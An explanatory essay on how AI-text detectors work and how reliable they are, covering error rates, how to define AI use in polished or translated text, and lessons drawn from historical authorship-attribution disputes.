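# How reliable AI-text detectors are as evidence of AI use, and whom their false positives hit

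## What AI-text detectors measure and what audits ask of them

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting one word after another, and their output differs from most human writing in ways that software can measure or learn. Researchers were already building detectors for weaker models in 2019. Many more appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their use has since spread well beyond the classroom. Pangram, a commercial detector, now has a partnership with the newsletter platform Substack, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and deals with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and with a service that scans manuscripts.

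A detector returns a score or a label, and its user must decide what that proves. An editor may have to judge whether it justifies rejecting a manuscript, and a researcher whether it supports reporting that a fifth of a website was machine-generated. The score alone isn't enough, because the answer depends on how often the detector errs and on whose writing.

### Counting the errors

A detector can err by flagging a text that a person wrote or by passing one that a model wrote. OpenAI released a classifier on January 31, 2023. Its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts in an English "challenge set" and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. The table separates the two kinds of error for a hypothetical audit of 1,000 texts, 900 by people and 100 by a model, in which the classifier erred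 at exactly those rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| AI-written | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

A flag is the detector's verdict that a text is AI-generated. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 81 out of 900, or 9%. Sensitivity, which many papers call "recall" or "true-positive rate", is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, here 26 out of 100. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so computing it requires texts of known authorship. The auditor sees only the bottom row, which shows 107 flags. Of these, 81 would be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the share of wrong flags depends on the proportion of AI-written texts as well as on the detector.

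OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The company had warned at launch that the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did much worse outside English and sometimes mislabelled human writing with high confidence, and had asked people not to base decisions mainly on its results. The episode is a poor guide to current detectors. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 495 passages that people had written before 2022, and neither flagged any.

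Most detectors give a text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026), a paper on screening web posts, calibrates the threshold using only texts written by people. It picks a tolerable false-positive rate and sets the threshold so that this share of the texts scores above it. With 3,000 texts and a target rate of 0.1%, three texts score above the threshold.

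Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text as AI-written reduces false positives but lets more AI text through, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding false-positive rate. In commercial products, the vendor chooses this tradeoff. Pangram, for example, tuned version 3.1 so that a false positive was five times less likely than a miss. Auditors still choose which verdicts count as flags, and that choice can greatly change the measured false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose by an order of magnitude when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flags.

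### Counting features of style

The oldest way to score a text is stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which scholars have used since the nineteenth century to identify authors. It measures how often a writer uses function words such as "the" and "of", how long the sentences are, and how varied the vocabulary is. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains that function words are useful because writers choose them without thinking and so find them hard to disguise. The same measurements can distinguish human writing from AI writing. In *Distinguishing ChatGPT(-3.5, -4)-generated and human-written papers through Japanese stylometric analysis* (2023), the rate of function words alone separated the human-written papers from the ChatGPT-generated ones with an average accuracy of 94.9%.

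In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) built a present-day version simple enough to follow by hand. For each text they compute 14 numbers, including the average sentence length, the share of long words, the share of punctuation, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly the text uses different words). They rescale the numbers to make them comparable, multiply each by a weight fitted on example texts, add the results and convert the sum into a probability.

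On a mix of eight models and five kinds of writing, half of it human, this method classified 91.7% of texts correctly. It relied mostly on two features. The AI texts had a lexical diversity two standard deviations above the human average and an entropy one standard deviation above it. Accuracy fell to 79.5% on texts from GPT-OSS 120B and to 78.6% on texts from GPT-5.4-mini, both OpenAI models. Accuracy also depends on whether the model wrote the text or only edited it. When a model edited a person's text, lexical diversity barely rose and entropy fell, so the edited text stayed close to human text on these measures. Even at 91.7% accuracy, the method misclassifies about one text in twelve, which is too many to justify accusing anyone.

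### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its output ought to look likely to another language model. Perplexity puts a number on that. It measures how surprising a text is, word by word, to a given language model, and a low value means a predictable text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it as one over the probability of the whole text, adjusted for length:

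perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first word, p₂ the probability it assigned to the second word given the first, and so on through all N words. Taking the Nth root turns the product into a kind of average, so that texts of different lengths can be compared.

The textbook also gives a numerical example, using a small model that predicts each word from only the previous one. The model's probabilities come from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. The end of the sentence counts as a word, so the example has five steps.

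| Word | "I want English food" | "I want Chinese food" |
|---|---|---|
| I (opening the sentence) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| want (after "I") | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| English / Chinese (after "want") | 0.0011 | 0.0065 |
| food (after "English" / "Chinese") | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| end of sentence (after "food") | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Product | 0.0000309 | 0.00019 |
| Perplexity | 8.0 | 5.6 |

For the English version, one divided by the product is about 32,400, and the fifth root of that is 8.0. This is roughly the perplexity of a model that gives eight words equal probability at every step.

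The two sentences differ in one word, which is not evidence of who or what wrote them. The Chinese version scores as more machine-like only because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often than for English food. Raw perplexity measures how well a text fits a model's training data, and plenty of human writing fits very well. Much of the worry about non-native writers comes from this. Emi and Spero (2024) point out an extreme case in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*: perplexity methods fail on the Declaration of Independence, a famous document that is in the training data.

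Perplexity can also make AI text look human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes the answer predictable, but a detector has only the answer, and without the request, "capybara" and "black holes" are a very unlikely combination. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for human writing, so a detector that relied on perplexity alone would classify it as human.

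Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this by running two closely related models over the same text. It computes the log-perplexity of the words actually on the page under one model. At each position both models also assign a probability to every possible next word, and the method measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other, averaged over the text. Hans and colleagues call this quantity cross-perplexity. It estimates how surprising a machine's own continuation would have been at that point, given the odd subject. The score is the ratio:

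Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

Human writing averages around 1, and machine text falls below that. The capybara passage scored 0.73, under the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars flagged it correctly. (Low means machine here, so the threshold works upside down.)

In 2024 Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. It still had trouble with famous texts. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the eleven well-known texts in the test were classified as machine-written. Hans and colleagues accept this because they take such a score to mean that a language model would be likely to produce the text, whoever wrote it first. When Cui and colleagues replaced some letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets, the sensitivity of Binoculars fell from 75.5% to 4.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Restoring the ordinary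 letters raised it to 56.3%.

### Learning from labelled examples

Makers of supervised classifiers collect many texts known to be written by humans or by AI, then train a neural network, usually a language model itself, to tell the two groups apart. This method doesn't require a theory of how the groups differ. OpenAI's withdrawn detector was a supervised classifier.

Emi and Spero describe how Pangram built its early versions from about 28 million human documents dating from 2021 or earlier. For each human text in the training set, a language model wrote a "mirror" on the same subject and at about the same length, such as a three-star review of the same business. Without this matching, the classifier might learn to treat length or topic as a sign of AI. Adding more random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 per type of writing. They then ran the partly trained classifier over the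 pool of human texts, added some of the texts it wrongly flagged to the training set along with AI mirrors of them, and trained it again, repeating the cycle for as long as the results improved. On human texts held out of this process, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. These are the company's own figures from 2024, for mostly the same kinds of writing that the classifier was trained on.

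The drawback is that the network's weights do not translate into a list of features that an accused writer could dispute. The families also overlap in commercial products. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and "burstiness" (how much perplexity varies across a text), while Shan and colleagues list its 2026 version as a supervised classifier.

A newer route is simply to ask a general-purpose model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and one fixed prompt, which asked them to list their evidence with quotations and then estimate what share of the prose an AI had produced. In 2024 this hardly worked: GPT-4o got 55% on prose. Now Gemini 4 Carbon catches 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and it flagged one of 9,687 English human texts where Pangram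 flagged none. (One of the co-authors works at Pangram, which makes the result a bit more convincing.)

The explanations are an advantage, though some have nothing to do with style. For about one human text in ten, Claude Opus 5.5's explanation was that a date in the text meant the text must predate language models. When it gave that explanation for texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose dropped from 80% to 35%.

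### Resemblance and records

All of these methods identify AI text by its resemblance to what models write. Pangram calls detection "a problem of author identification", treating a language model as an author with its own writing habits. Inferring authorship from resemblance can fail when a person happens to write like a model or when someone tells a model to write differently. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught every passage generated from a plain prompt but missed 10% of those in which the model had five samples of a real author's writing to imitate.

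Provenance is how a text came to be written, including which parts a person produced and which parts a model produced. Some tools record it during writing. The main example is a watermark, where the model favours words from a set that the developer can later identify, and a checker tests whether the text contains more of them than chance would allow. An edit log, such as a word processor's version history, records what somebody typed, pasted and revised. Cui and colleagues say that watermarks "solve a different problem", since they require control over the model that produced the text. Many freely available models carry no watermark, so its absence proves little, and Emi and Spero note that rewording the text with another model can remove one. A log may show that a paragraph was pasted without showing where it came from. Still, watermarks and logs are both traces of how the text was produced,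 which a detector's score is not.

Recorded provenance may become more common. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, it said it was researching "provenance techniques" for text, and the Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2026 that Claude was adding a watermark to its text. For now, most audits rely on the wording alone.

### One text or thousands

Auditors use flags for two purposes. One is to reach a finding about a particular document. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta investigated a story by the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize after an accusation that AI had written it. According to Desai and colleagues, the magazine consulted Claude and was widely mocked. The author was cleared of misconduct. In a case like this, a mistake harms a particular person, even if the detector is accurate on average. Mikros notes that US federal judges consider a technique's known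 or potential error rate before admitting expert evidence based on it.

A detector's flag can also be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. The journal PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts as AI-generated. But it passed 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human, so an editor learns rather little from the absence of a flag.

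The other purpose is to estimate how much of a body of writing, such as a journal's output or a year of web pages, is AI-generated. Individual verdicts can be wrong as long as the auditor knows how often the detector errs. Auditors usually measure this by running the detector on control text, which is known to be human-written, often because it predates ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) does this for the web with a freely available detector, which flagged 1,593 of 20,100 control pages, about 8%. These flags were almost certainly false positives rather than detections of early machine text, because Pangram 4 flagged only two of the 20,100 pages, and neither was among the 1,593.

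An error rate of 8% would make that detector useless against the owner of any one page. It is tolerable for an estimate, because the researchers know the rate and can allow for the false flags they should expect in later pages. They also need to allow for misses, which are harder to measure. On a benchmark of non-English texts, the free detector caught 36% of the AI texts, against 71% for Pangram 4, so a raw count of its flags there would be far too low. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could measure false positives on years of essays from before ChatGPT, but it could not measure misses, because there was no way of knowing which of the later applicants had used AI.

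## Deciding what counts as AI use

An auditor can't measure a detector's false-positive rate until somebody decides which texts are human-written, and for many documents this isn't obvious. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to change text the user had supplied.

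Years before ChatGPT, the reviewer of a machine-learning paper wrote, "The results is quite surprising, and analysis is quite thorough." In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had a language model polish the review, and the sentence became "The findings are quite surprising, and the analysis is comprehensive." The detector Pangram classified the polished review as AI-generated.

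Whether Pangram was wrong depends on the rules the reviewer worked under. The machine-learning conference ICML banned its 2025 reviewers from using language models at all, so the flag would have identified a real violation there. It would have been a false accusation at EMNLP, a language-processing conference that let its 2025 reviewers use the models for paraphrasing and proofreading, "but not for the content of the (meta-)reviews".

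### From spell-checking to full generation

The table lists ways of using a model, from least to most involvement, and whether flagging each one would be an error. The answer depends on whether the audit looks for AI wording or AI content, meaning ideas, arguments or judgements that came from the model.

| Use of a model | Flag, if the audit looks for AI wording | Flag, if the audit looks for AI content |
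|---|---|---|
| None | Error | Error |
| Spelling and grammar fixes | Error, on most readings | Error |
| Light polishing of a finished draft | Correct | Error |
| Translation of the writer's own text | Correct | Error |
| Heavy rewriting | Correct | Depends on what the model added |
| Expanding the writer's notes into prose | Correct | Mostly correct |
| Writing the whole text from a prompt | Correct | Correct |

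Only the cases at the top and bottom of the table are easy to classify. The two audits differ most on translation, because the model chooses nearly every word but, if it translates properly, contributes none of the ideas. Heavy rewriting is the least clear case, because a model told to make a paragraph "more detailed" has to add details that the writer may or may not have had in mind.

It also matters how the person's and the model's contributions are mixed. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, an auditor can in principle mark the boundary. Thai and colleagues contrast this with a model paraphrasing a person's paragraph. Even if the model replaced every word with a synonym, the ideas would still be the person's, so no word would belong wholly to either. *MixDetect* (2026) adds that very different kinds of editing can produce the same total, so it splits the total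 into scope (how much of the text the model edited) multiplied by intensity (how heavily). In an invented example, a model that edits a fifth of an essay at an intensity of 0.9 and one that edits nine-tenths of it at 0.2 both score 0.18. A model may have written a whole section of the first essay, while the second probably just had a thorough proofread.

It also matters whether AI drafted a text or edited it. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues distinguish a text's creator from its editor. They argue that the usual labels of human, AI and mixed are too coarse for rules that treat a polished human draft differently from an AI draft disguised as human writing.

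*Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing by humans. The editing raised AI scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. If the editor used no AI, a flag caused by the editing is an error whichever definition of AI use is used in the audit.

### How EditLens turns editing into a score

EditLens, a detector that Thai and colleagues built, puts a number on the middle of the scale. To train it, they took human texts from before 2022 and had language models edit them with 303 different instructions, from fixing grammar to a complete recast. They then measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine distance between two such lists is near zero when the texts are nearly the same. Two cutoffs convert the distance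 into a score:

score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Edited text counts as fully human if its distance from the original is below 0.03, a value Thai and colleagues chose by reading edits and judging which were too small to affect authorship. Text counts as fully AI-generated above 0.15, the value that best separated texts a model had written from scratch from the most heavily edited human ones. An edit at a distance of 0.09, halfway between the two, scores 0.5. The trained detector receives only the finished text and has to estimate the score from it.

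EditLens estimates how much a text differs from its original draft, without access to that draft. It does not estimate whose ideas the text contains, so a person's own essay can score above the upper cutoff after enough AI rewriting.

The threshold depends heavily on what counts as AI use. Thai and colleagues set the cutoff for the version trained with cosine distance at 0.039 to separate human texts from those with any AI involvement, and at 0.960 to separate fully AI-generated texts from everything else. Accuracy was 93.8% with the first cutoff and 96.4% with the second, but almost every text scoring between them counts as AI use under the first and not under the second.

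Pangram, which employs several of the EditLens researchers, built version 3.0 of its detector on this work. Pangram (2025) says the product sorts text into four categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Spelling fixes, updated phrasing and translation count as light assistance, while added detail and changes of tone count as moderate. The company concedes that placing the lines is "more of an art than a science". At launch, the free version showed only two categories, with light assistance labeled human and moderate assistance labeled AI, so free and paying users could get different labels for the same essay.

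Pangram also published a demonstration in which ChatGPT edited a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways. The argument remained the human author's in all three versions. The version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52 and was labelled "lightly edited", the version with more vibrant language scored 0.79 ("moderately edited"), and the version rewritten in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89 ("fully AI").

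These numbers don't carry over between versions. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, May 2026) rescaled the score so that light assistance runs from 0.25 to 0.5 and anything from 0.75 up counts as AI. An auditor who reads an old score of 0.52 against the new bands would classify the journal clean-up as moderate assistance.

### What detectors do with polished reviews

Saha and colleagues tested whether a conference could enforce a rule that allows polishing and nothing more. They started with 3,499 peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and used language models to produce further reviews of the same papers, at graded levels of involvement:

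- **Basic prompt:** the model gets the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines.
- **Elaborate prompt:** the model also gets published advice on how to review well.
- **Human input:** the model gets the key points of a real review and expands them, from 163 words to 679 on average.
- **Polished:** the model gets a finished human review, without the paper, and improves its grammar, flow and clarity.
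- **Human:** the original review.

To keep the polishing honest, the researchers told the model to preserve the content and threw out any polished review that had grown by more than a quarter. They then ran five detectors: Pangram 3.0, GPTZero and three freely available methods that rely on how predictable a text is. The commercial detectors gave these labels to polished reviews in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts (the "Mixed" row is the remainder):

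| Label | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.7% | 10.5% |
| Mixed | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |

If the rules allow AI polishing and only the label "AI" counts as a flag, the false-positive rates are 3.1% and 3.4%. Saha and colleagues chose this reading because it gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt, and they still call the result unacceptable. If all of the roughly 75,000 reviews at the NeurIPS 2025 conference had been polished human drafts, a 3% rate would mean about 2,250 wrongful accusations.

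Counting "Mixed" as a flag too raises the rates to 25.3% for Pangram and 89.5% for GPTZero. That choice is plausible, since Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) also count both labels as AI in *SnapJudge*, where they test Pangram 4, the current version, though on a different task. If the conference bans language models altogether, every polished review is a violation, and the same table then gives miss rates of 74.7% for Pangram and 10.5% for GPTZero. Pangram therefore looks better for a conference that allows polishing, and GPTZero for one that forbids it.

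Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. These rates may be a little low, since the reviews are public and could have been in the detectors' training data. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of the free detectors, flagged 4.6% of polished reviews and caught only about 70% of those an AI wrote from the paper alone. Binoculars, also free, flagged just 0.1% of polished reviews but caught only about a fifth of the fully generated ones.

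The rate for polished reviews also depends on details that a conference can't see. Pangram flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen 3, a freely available model. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of them human, 11 mixed and none AI. When they used ordinary translation services to translate reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, the share labelled AI ranged from about 1% to 4.5%. These rates don't carry over directly to whole papers, because a review is short enough to fit in one of the windows into which Pangram divides a text. NeurIPS rejected submissions in 2026 over the share of their windows that Pangram had flagged.

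Careless prompts changed the rate much more. When a reviewer attached the paper, forgot to ask the model to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit, the model tended to add its own points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results AI. It's hard to call all of those flags errors, even though the reviewer meant to follow the rule. One polished review asked for ablation studies (experiments that remove parts of a method), which the excerpt from the reviewer's draft doesn't mention.

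Pangram labelled as AI 92.6% of the reviews expanded from key points. Saha and colleagues count that as a success in their main results, because expanding notes goes beyond polishing. Later they object to Pangram's estimate that 21% of reviews at the 2026 ICLR, another machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated, partly because Pangram gives the label "AI" to reviews with real human input. Both positions are defensible, because a review expanded from notes breaks a polishing-only rule but isn't fully AI-generated.

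### Two counts of the same conference

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, instead judge AI use by a text's ideas. Their tool, also named Sem-Detect, relies on the observation that language models asked to peer-review the same paper tend to make the same points, while human reviewers make more unusual ones.

A language model first extracts the individual claims from each review. The tool compares the evaluations, suggestions and questions among them with the claims in three AI-generated reviews of the same paper, and measures how similar each is to its closest match. A classifier then combines these similarities with measures of wording such as perplexity, and labels the review as human, refined by a model, or fully AI-generated. In the tests, the average similarity was typically about 0.73 for AI reviews and 0.64 for both human and refined ones, so refining a review with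 a model did not make its claims noticeably more similar to those in AI-generated reviews.

Duarte and colleagues ran Sem-Detect on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and set the results beside those of EditLens.

| Tool | AI-generated | Refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true shares, and Duarte and colleagues don't claim to settle which tool is right. In their test on older reviews of known origin, Sem-Detect classified 35% of human reviews as refined. If it did the same here, about half of the ICLR reviews would have to be human for it to label 34% as human. That estimate is closer to EditLens's figure than the 34% in the table.

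The gap in the first column is harder to explain by detection errors. Sem-Detect caught about two-thirds of AI reviews when they came from models missing from its training data. Correcting for the missed reviews raises its 5% to roughly 8%, still a third of the EditLens figure. When Pangram ran version 3.0 on ICLR reviews from 2022, the detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated, so EditLens probably isn't flagging many untouched human reviews either.

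Much of the difference therefore probably comes from reviews in which a person had the opinions and a model wrote most of the sentences. EditLens classifies a text as AI once the wording has changed enough, while Sem-Detect tends to classify it as refined if the opinions are distinctive. This explanation would fit Pangram's treatment of the expanded key points, but nobody has tested it on the ICLR reviews.

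Sem-Detect's dividing line can also fail, because a human reviewer who raises only obvious objections will resemble the AI reviews, and Duarte and colleagues accept that better models may one day produce original points. The method also needs AI-generated text for comparison. An auditor can generate reviews of a known paper, but has no equivalent for a short story or a personal statement.

### Refined abstracts and proxy rates

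*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for light editing. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash refine 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025. They counted any score of 0.50 or more as a flag.

| Period | Version | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
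| 2013–2015 | Original | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–2015 | Refined | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| 2023–2025 | Original | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–2025 | Refined | 80.1% | 48.5% |

Karr and colleagues call their error rates proxy rates because they labelled the texts by origin, without knowing how each was written. They counted original abstracts as human and anything Gemini produced as AI. The human label is safe for originals from 2013–2015, but scientists may have used a model for those from 2023–2025, so a flag on a recent original may be correct.

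The AI-refined abstracts could be labelled human or AI. Their 80.1% flag rate is a false-positive rate if the label follows the original writer, and the sensitivity if it follows the last one. Karr and colleagues report the figure both ways, and headline the false-positive rate as "AI-assisted false-positive risk".

These texts did involve AI. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose, make it sound more human-like and change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Pangram flagged none of the 2013–2015 originals and 64% of their refined versions, so it was responding to Gemini's changes and gave good evidence of AI involvement in the wording. Karr and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the sensitivity concerns "traces of model intervention in the wording, not ownership of the ideas", and that they did not verify the edits as grammar-only, which fits poorly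 with their description of the same edits as "guideline-compliant". Their argument holds where an institution allows this kind of rewriting and treats the score as proof of misconduct, but it doesn't show that the detectors misread the text.

Pangram flagged 3.1% of polished reviews in one study and 64 to 80% of refined abstracts in the other. The studies used different prompts, kinds of text, polishing models and Pangram versions. Saha and colleagues also counted only the label "AI", while Karr and colleagues used a score. Moving that score's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changed the result for the recent abstracts (79.8%), so the exact threshold doesn't explain the gap. Nobody has varied the other factors one at a time, and there is no single false-positive rate for polished text that an auditor can look up.

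### Writing the rule before scoring

An auditor can avoid much of this by writing down, before running any detector, which uses count as AI use and which detector output counts as a flag. For a conference that allows polishing, the rule might read:

> A review breaks the rule if a language model supplied any of its judgements or arguments. Using a model to correct, polish or translate the reviewer's own text does not break it. Only the label "AI" from the detector version named here counts as a flag.

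Defining AI use before seeing the scores matters because someone who has already seen them can pick the definition that gives the more interesting result. EditLens's scores for the ICLR reviews could be reported as 24% AI use, or as 56% if refined reviews are counted.

A written rule also determines what the auditor has to test. Under the rule above, flags on permitted uses count as false positives, so the auditor should polish and translate some of the control text and count the flags on those versions separately. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the untouched reviews and 3.1% of the polished ones. An audit that reported only the first figure would have understated the risk to reviewers who followed the rules.

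Writing the rule may also show that the detector can't enforce it. Shan and colleagues found that their simple style features separated edited text from generated text better than neural editing detectors did, but the neural detectors were better at telling whether text had been edited at all. A rule about the origin of ideas needs evidence beyond the wording, such as drafts, a disclosure or a comparison like Sem-Detect's.

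The auditor should state explicitly whether translation counts as AI use, because non-native writers have reasons to polish and translate that other writers don't. Some draft in their first language, while others write in English and want the phrasing to sound natural. In one of the polishing prompts that Saha and colleagues used, the reviewer explains that they are not a native speaker and asks for the text "as a native speaker would write it". After Pangram published its scores for ICLR 2026, a reviewer who had written in Chinese and translated with GPT reported that two of their reviews were marked as moderately edited, two as heavily edited and one as lightly edited, although the company's description puts translation under light assistance. Masrour and colleagues include academic writing that had gone through Google Translate among their human texts and count a flag on it as a false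 positive (there was one in 600). If the rule doesn't cover translation, the auditor will be relying on the vendor's current categories, mostly to judge people working in their second language.

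## What authorship attribution shows about error rates

Scholars have tried to identify authors by their style since at least 1887, when Thomas Mendenhall published a study of how often different authors use words of each length. AI detection is a young branch of this work. Researchers in the older field have had time to learn how such inferences go wrong, including in one famous case where the evidence looked well tested.

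### A list of two, or everybody

The Federalist Papers are 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pen name in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had a claim to the same twelve. In a 1964 book, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to determine who wrote them, relying mainly on function words such as "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly at all. An essay without "upon" is therefore more probable if Madison wrote it than if Hamilton did, and the ratio of those two probabilities is the factor by which to multiply the odds that Madison was the author. Mosteller and Wallace combined the factors for many such words into odds for each essay, and the odds favoured Madison for all twelve. In an early report on the work, from 1963, the weakest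 case was No. 55, at about 80 to 1.

The conditions were nearly ideal. Historians had already narrowed the field to two men, so any evidence against Hamilton was evidence for Madison. Both had left plenty of undisputed writing, some of it in the same series of essays. Choosing from a list that must contain the true author is called closed-set attribution. If the true author is missing from the list, the calculation still favors one candidate, and the odds can look just as strong.

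Authorship verification asks whether one particular person or someone else wrote a text, without a fixed list of candidates. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most successful techniques, the impostors method, which compares the disputed text with the suspect's writing and with "impostor" texts by other people. The program picks a random subset of the features it has measured, such as strings of four letters, and checks whether the disputed text is closer to the suspect's writing than to the impostors'. It repeats this many times with different features, and points to the suspect only if the suspect's writing is consistently closer. The method can work on texts as short as 500 words.

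AI detection is a verification problem, although its two possible answers make it look like a closed set. An auditor is asking whether a language model wrote the text or anybody else did. "Human" isn't a candidate in the way that Madison was, because it covers billions of people, and the makers of a detector have sampled very few of them. As in other verification problems, the dangerous error is a false match, here with a person outside the sample who happens to write like a language model.

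### A poem that passed every test

In 1612 Thomas Thorpe, the publisher of Shakespeare's sonnets, brought out "A Funeral Elegy", a 578-line poem in memory of William Peter, signed only "W. S." Donald Foster came across it on microfilm while working on his doctorate, according to the Deseret News report *Elegy attributed to Shakespeare after much ado* (1996).

In his 1989 book on the Elegy, Foster ran 17 tests of style on features such as common words, run-on lines and hyphenated compounds. For each test he worked out the range expected of a late Shakespeare poem, then checked the Elegy and forty other poems from 1610–13 against it. The Elegy passed all 17 tests, while only two of the other poems passed as many as five. Even so, Foster called Shakespeare only a possible author, "perhaps even a strong possibility".

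Foster became much more confident after building Shaxicon, a database of the rare words in Shakespeare's plays. In December 1995 he announced that the poem was Shakespeare's "beyond all reasonable doubt". The New York Times put the story on its front page, and three textbook publishers added the poem to their editions of Shakespeare, as the Washington Examiner's *The Standard Reader* recounts. Many readers thought the verse was too dull to be Shakespeare's. Foster's collaborator Richard Abrams replied that the technical evidence was so firm that people's idea of the "Shakespearean" would have to change.

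The Elegy passed all 17 of Foster's tests and none of the forty controls came close, but the way he picked the tests made this result less reliable than it sounds. *Glass Slippers and Seven-League Boots* (Elliott and Valenza, 1997) retells an objection that MacDonald Jackson made in 1991. Foster had identified nine common words that Shakespeare used at a nearly constant rate in his plays, then dropped four of them ("by", "in", "to" and "with") as poor indicators of style. The Elegy fell outside Shakespeare's range on exactly those four. When Elliott and Valenza put the missing tests back, the poem failed five of eleven common-word tests. It also contained "in the" 23 times, while no passage of Shakespeare's verse that they checked at the same length had more than 14.

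Craig (2002), in *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S.*, found that Foster hadn't used the same range for every test. On the range Foster said he was using, the Elegy should have failed three of the 17 tests by his own figures. On the looser range that let it pass those three, it would have failed a different one. When Craig re-ran eleven of the common-word tests on his own collection of texts, the Elegy passed three on Foster's main range and seven on the most generous. Some results changed because of small choices in counting. For instance, Foster's source lists 190 uses of "that" in *The Tempest*, while Craig counts 206 because he splits "that's" into two words.

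So the forty control poems weren't a fair measure of the false-positive rate, because Foster had chosen words and adjusted ranges to suit the Elegy (probably without realising it), and nobody had done the same for them. To find out how often his procedure would wrongly attribute a poem to Shakespeare, he would have had to fix the tests first and then run them on poems he hadn't used to choose them. He had correctly named the author of *Primary Colors*, an anonymous novel about Bill Clinton's first presidential campaign, but a few successes are little evidence of how often a method fails.

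The case ended when Gilles Monsarrat, who was translating the poem into French, noticed how much it resembled the work of the playwright John Ford. He published his argument in May 2002, and Foster conceded in June. In *An elegy to the error*, Foster (2002) wrote that he had noticed the likeness years before but had taken Ford for an imitator of W. S., and had thought that Ford, who knew the Peter family, wouldn't have deceived them. Foster had therefore ruled out the true author for reasons unrelated to style.

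Elliott and Valenza drew a general rule from the affair, that an imperfect test is much better at ruling people out than at picking one person out. In their example, Cinderella's size-five slipper rules out a woman with size-ten feet, but it fits plenty of other women. Their own tests rejected a text if it lacked something Shakespeare always did. None of 69 blocks of undisputed Shakespeare verse failed more than two of their 14 standard tests, but the Elegy failed three. With further tests added, it failed 13 of 22. That total deserves some caution, because the extra tests included ones that Jackson had already reported the poem failing.

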